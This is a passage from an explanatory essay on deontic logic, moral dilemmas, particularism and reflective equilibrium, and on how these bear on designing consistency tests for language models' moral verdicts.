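- Daniel: 2*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 6*q*

If *q* is 0.8, we should expect 2 mistakes from Clara and 3.2 from Daniel. If *q* is 0.3, we should expect 7 from Clara and 6.2 from Daniel. The expected numbers are equal when *q* is 0.5. So applying a rule without exception reduces mistakes if the rule is more likely to be right than wrong, and increases them if it is more likely to be wrong. The auditor cannot find out which is true by checking for consistency.

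Clara's ten mistakes are easier to correct, because changing one rule would fix them all. That is a good reason to prefer consistent systems when somebody reviews the rules, but if nobody does, ten patients go without pain relief instead of two.

### Moral dilemmas

Clara shows that consistency is not enough. Some philosophers also deny that good judgment always requires it, because they think that a person can have duties that conflict. SDL excludes this possibility:

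1. OA, a premise.
2. O¬A, a premise.
3. OA → PA, which is axiom D.
4. PA, from lines 1 and 3.
5. ¬O¬A, from line 4 by the definition of P.

Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. The contradiction depends on axiom D, because lines 1 and 2 are compatible on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains that the contradictory of "you ought to do A" is "it is not the case that you ought to do A", not "you ought not to do A".

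#### Williams on Agamemnon

In *Ethical consistency* (2009), an essay from 1965, the British philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If I discover that two of my beliefs conflict, I have a reason to think that one of them is false, but when two of my desires conflict, I may satisfy one and still feel the loss of the other. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire in this respect, because a duty I decide not to act on can remain as regret. If that is right, two conflicting duties are not always evidence of a mistake.

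One of Williams's examples was Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail for Troy. It looks as though he both ought and ought not to kill her. Williams thought it clearer to say that Agamemnon has two duties, to further the expedition and not to kill his daughter, and that circumstances prevent him from meeting both.

This description avoids having both OA and O¬A, but two other plausible principles still lead to a contradiction. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses the example of Mary, who has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at a distant gym at the same time:

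1. Mary ought to be at the airport at seven.
2. Mary ought to be at the gym at seven.
3. Mary cannot do both.
4. Mary ought to do both, from lines 1 and 2 by agglomeration (the principle that if you have two duties, you have a duty to do both things).
5. It is not the case that Mary ought to do both, from line 3, because "ought" implies "can".

Williams rejected agglomeration, the principle that if a person ought to do each of two things, they ought to do both. Without this principle, Mary, for example, can consistently think that she ought to do each of two things without thinking that she ought to do both.

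Giving up agglomeration altogether also blocks reasonable inferences. In an example that Beirlaen takes from John Horty, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We naturally conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but SDL needs agglomeration to derive this from the two duties. Beirlaen suggests allowing agglomeration only when the person can fulfil both duties. This permits the inference about Smith, who can refuse to fight and still perform alternative service, but blocks line 4, because Mary cannot be in two places at once.

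Beirlaen's restriction has an odd consequence if whatever follows from the content of a duty is also a duty. Mary ought to be at the airport, so she ought to be at the airport or sing. The restricted rule combines this duty with her duty to be at the gym, because she can meet both by singing at the gym. She therefore ought to be at the gym and also either be at the airport or sing. Since she cannot be in both places, she can meet this combined duty only by singing. The restriction needs further work, because her two promises have nothing to do with singing.

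#### Marcus on consistent rules

Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, argued in 1980 that dilemmas do not make a moral code inconsistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. "Keep your promises" is consistent because there could be a world where nobody makes promises that clash. On this view, Mary's promises clash because of her circumstances, not because the rule is inconsistent.

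The definition fits how we usually think about rules. It would be strange to call promise-keeping incoherent because one person double-booked an evening. But the definition also sets a low standard for consistency. The encyclopedia gives the example of a defence lawyer who has a duty to keep a client's secrets and a duty to tell the court when the client lies under oath. The two rules are consistent on Marcus's definition because there could be a world in which clients never lie, but this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. Payette (2017) similarly distinguishes logical from normative inconsistency, and thinks a code can be normatively inconsistent without being logically inconsistent.

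In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. It makes no sense to say that her duty to save one child overrides the same duty to the other. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist can instead say that Sophie has only one duty, to save one child *or* the other. In symbols, O(A∨B) is true, but OA and OB are both false. This is consistent in SDL, and it seems right for someone who can rescue only one of two drowning strangers, though less clearly so for Sophie.

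The marking scheme for a test of moral judgment should not assume an answer to whether moral dilemmas exist. The response "Mary owes something to both friends and will have to let one down" describes a conflict that many thoughtful people recognise. But if one response from a model states that Mary must go to the airport, and another from the same model states that she is free not to, the two contradict each other even if dilemmas exist.

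### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, questions consistency on other grounds. Particularists think that good moral judgment does not depend on applying principles. Their main argument is that a feature may count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another, which Dancy calls the holism of reasons.

Some of the examples in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article are not about morality. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason in favour if the act is a protest against an unjust law. Even a promise does not always count in favour of doing what one promised, for example if I have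 already promised not to keep my next three promises.

If Dancy is right, a reasoner who treats lying as wrong in one case and harmless in the next may be responding correctly to differences between the cases. A test that requires the same feature to count in the same way every time would mark this as a mistake.

Critics reply that rational thought requires consistency, and that in ethics consistency means treating the same feature as the same reason wherever it occurs. Dancy answers that this assumes what they need to prove. In other areas, being consistent means only that our beliefs can all be true together, and he sees no reason for a stricter standard in ethics.

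His answer also shows that particularists reject conflicting beliefs and agree that two cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. They disagree with their opponents mainly about whether the judge must be able to state that difference as a principle. When a test describes the same case in different words, there is no relevant difference to justify a different verdict. Particularism therefore does not justify a model giving a different verdict when only the order of the answer options changes.

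The objection matters when comparing different cases. One of the two main ways that generalists, who think moral thought depends on principles, can defend those principles is to add conditions, so that a promise counts only if the promised act is not immoral and nobody forced the promise. Dancy replies that the absence of force is a background condition that allows the promise to be a reason, rather than itself a reason to keep the promise. He may be right, but the distinction hardly matters when comparing two cases, because the presence of force can justify a different verdict either way.

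Generalists can also limit their claim to a few basic reasons. W. D. Ross believed that the justice of an act always counts in its favour, even though an unjust act may sometimes be right overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, this makes Ross a generalist about prima facie duties but a particularist about what we ought to do, all things considered. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity (2018) discusses a similar middle position, on which some considerations can count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This seems the most plausible view, because illegality can count for or against an act, but it is hard to think of a case where an animal's pain counts in favour of causing it.

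People also need to be able to rely on one another, and on machines. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles* compares Gerry, who is predictable because he follows principles, with Patty, a particularist who is predictable because she judges each case well. They could be equally reliable, but we can examine Gerry's principles before he acts, whereas we can learn to trust Patty only by watching her decide many cases. Following principles is therefore a considerable advantage in a machine that will face situations nobody has tested it in.

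### Where a logic gets its authority

A model's answers about duties may disagree with standard deontic logic (SDL). Whether that counts against the model depends on why we trust SDL. Logicians have spent decades revising their systems because of puzzles such as Chisholm's, in which a logic gave results that seemed wrong. Agreement with a deontic logic is therefore partly agreement with the earlier judgments that shaped it.

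The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, whose account opens the dissertation *Virtuously Circular*, thought that all logic works this way. We accept a rule of inference because it fits the inferences we are willing to make, and we drop it if it leads to ones we cannot accept. We also judge particular inferences by whether they follow the rules. Goodman admitted that this looks "flagrantly circular", but thought the circle was virtuous because rules and judgments correct each other.

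John Rawls brought the idea into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method, we begin with considered judgments, those we make when we are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. We then look for principles that fit them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgments fit together. In the *narrow* version, we make only small changes to our original judgments. In the *wide* version, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and we may have to give up any of our original judgments.

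Faced with Ross's paradox, someone using the narrow method would keep the judgment that the inference about the letter is wrong, and would probably weaken the SDL principle that allows it. Someone using the wide method would also consider the pragmatic theory, on which the conclusion is true but misleading, and might then keep the principle and revise the judgment.

#### Does this make the test circular?

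Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required background theories to have some independent support to avoid circularity. A background theory adds nothing if it rests on the same judgments as the principle it is supposed to support. The pragmatic theory meets this condition because some evidence for it comes from how people understand negated sentences such as "you may not have cake or fruit", not from the letter.

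The same condition is useful for tests of language models. Suppose researchers reject SDL because of their judgment about the letter, choose a logic that fits that judgment, and mark a model wrong for disagreeing about the letter. The logic adds nothing, since the researchers could have marked the answer using their original judgment alone. The test is more informative if they choose the logic using one set of examples and test the model on others. A model that accepts the logic's basic principles but rejects their consequences in a new story is inconsistent, which is a problem whatever the researchers think about the letter.

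Critics of reflective equilibrium worry that making bad initial judgments fit together may not improve them. Ellis and McBrayer (2019), in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, call this the "garbage-in, garbage-out" objection. Someone could start with the firm conviction that killing at random is a duty and find principles to match. Stich, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, argues that the method also fails as a way to choose between different styles of reasoning. A gambler who expects red after a run of black, and who accepts a general rule to that effect, has made judgment and rule agree without reasoning well.

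Defenders reply that the wide method would expose the gambler to probability theory and the killer to every argument against killing. This helps, but may not change either's mind. Experts' judgments are also an imperfect starting point. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of moral problems affected professional philosophers, even when they had time to reflect and knew the subject well. Researchers who use experts' verdicts as gold labels should therefore check those verdicts for the same effects they look for in models.

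The circularity affects some consistency tests more than others. Gold labels for Ross's paradox or for Jones's duties depend heavily on disputed judgments, whereas the principle that rewording a question should not change its answer depends on hardly any. Anyone who rejected that principle would have trouble saying what their own answers meant.

### What a consistency check can still do

Checking for contradictions is still a good way to find mistakes, because it doesn't require agreement about the right answers. The check should flag verdicts that cannot both be true, but not a reasoner's open report that two duties conflict.

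A consistency test is also a fair way to find out whether someone applies a stated principle evenly. Suppose a company promises refunds to all customers who report a fault within 30 days. Researchers give its chatbot 100 requests that qualify, each in two versions that differ only in the customer's name. If the chatbot approves 90 requests with one set of names and 70 with the other, it has treated at least 20 pairs differently and broken the company's rule 40 times. Particularism doesn't excuse this, because the company chose the rule and customers rely on it. The test doesn't show whether 30 days is a fair limit.

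Logic can also help people examine the reasons behind a verdict. Suppose a model tells a tenant, "You ought to move out, because your landlord has asked you to." The landlord's request is a fact, so by Hume's argument it cannot establish the duty by itself. The explanation needs a further premise, such as "tenants ought to leave whenever their landlord asks". Once stated, this premise looks doubtful, since many tenants have a right to stay under their lease. The tenant can reject it, or ask the model about another case where a landlord has asked someone to leave. If the model says that the other tenant may stay, it has to give up the premise, change one of the verdicts or point to a difference between the cases.
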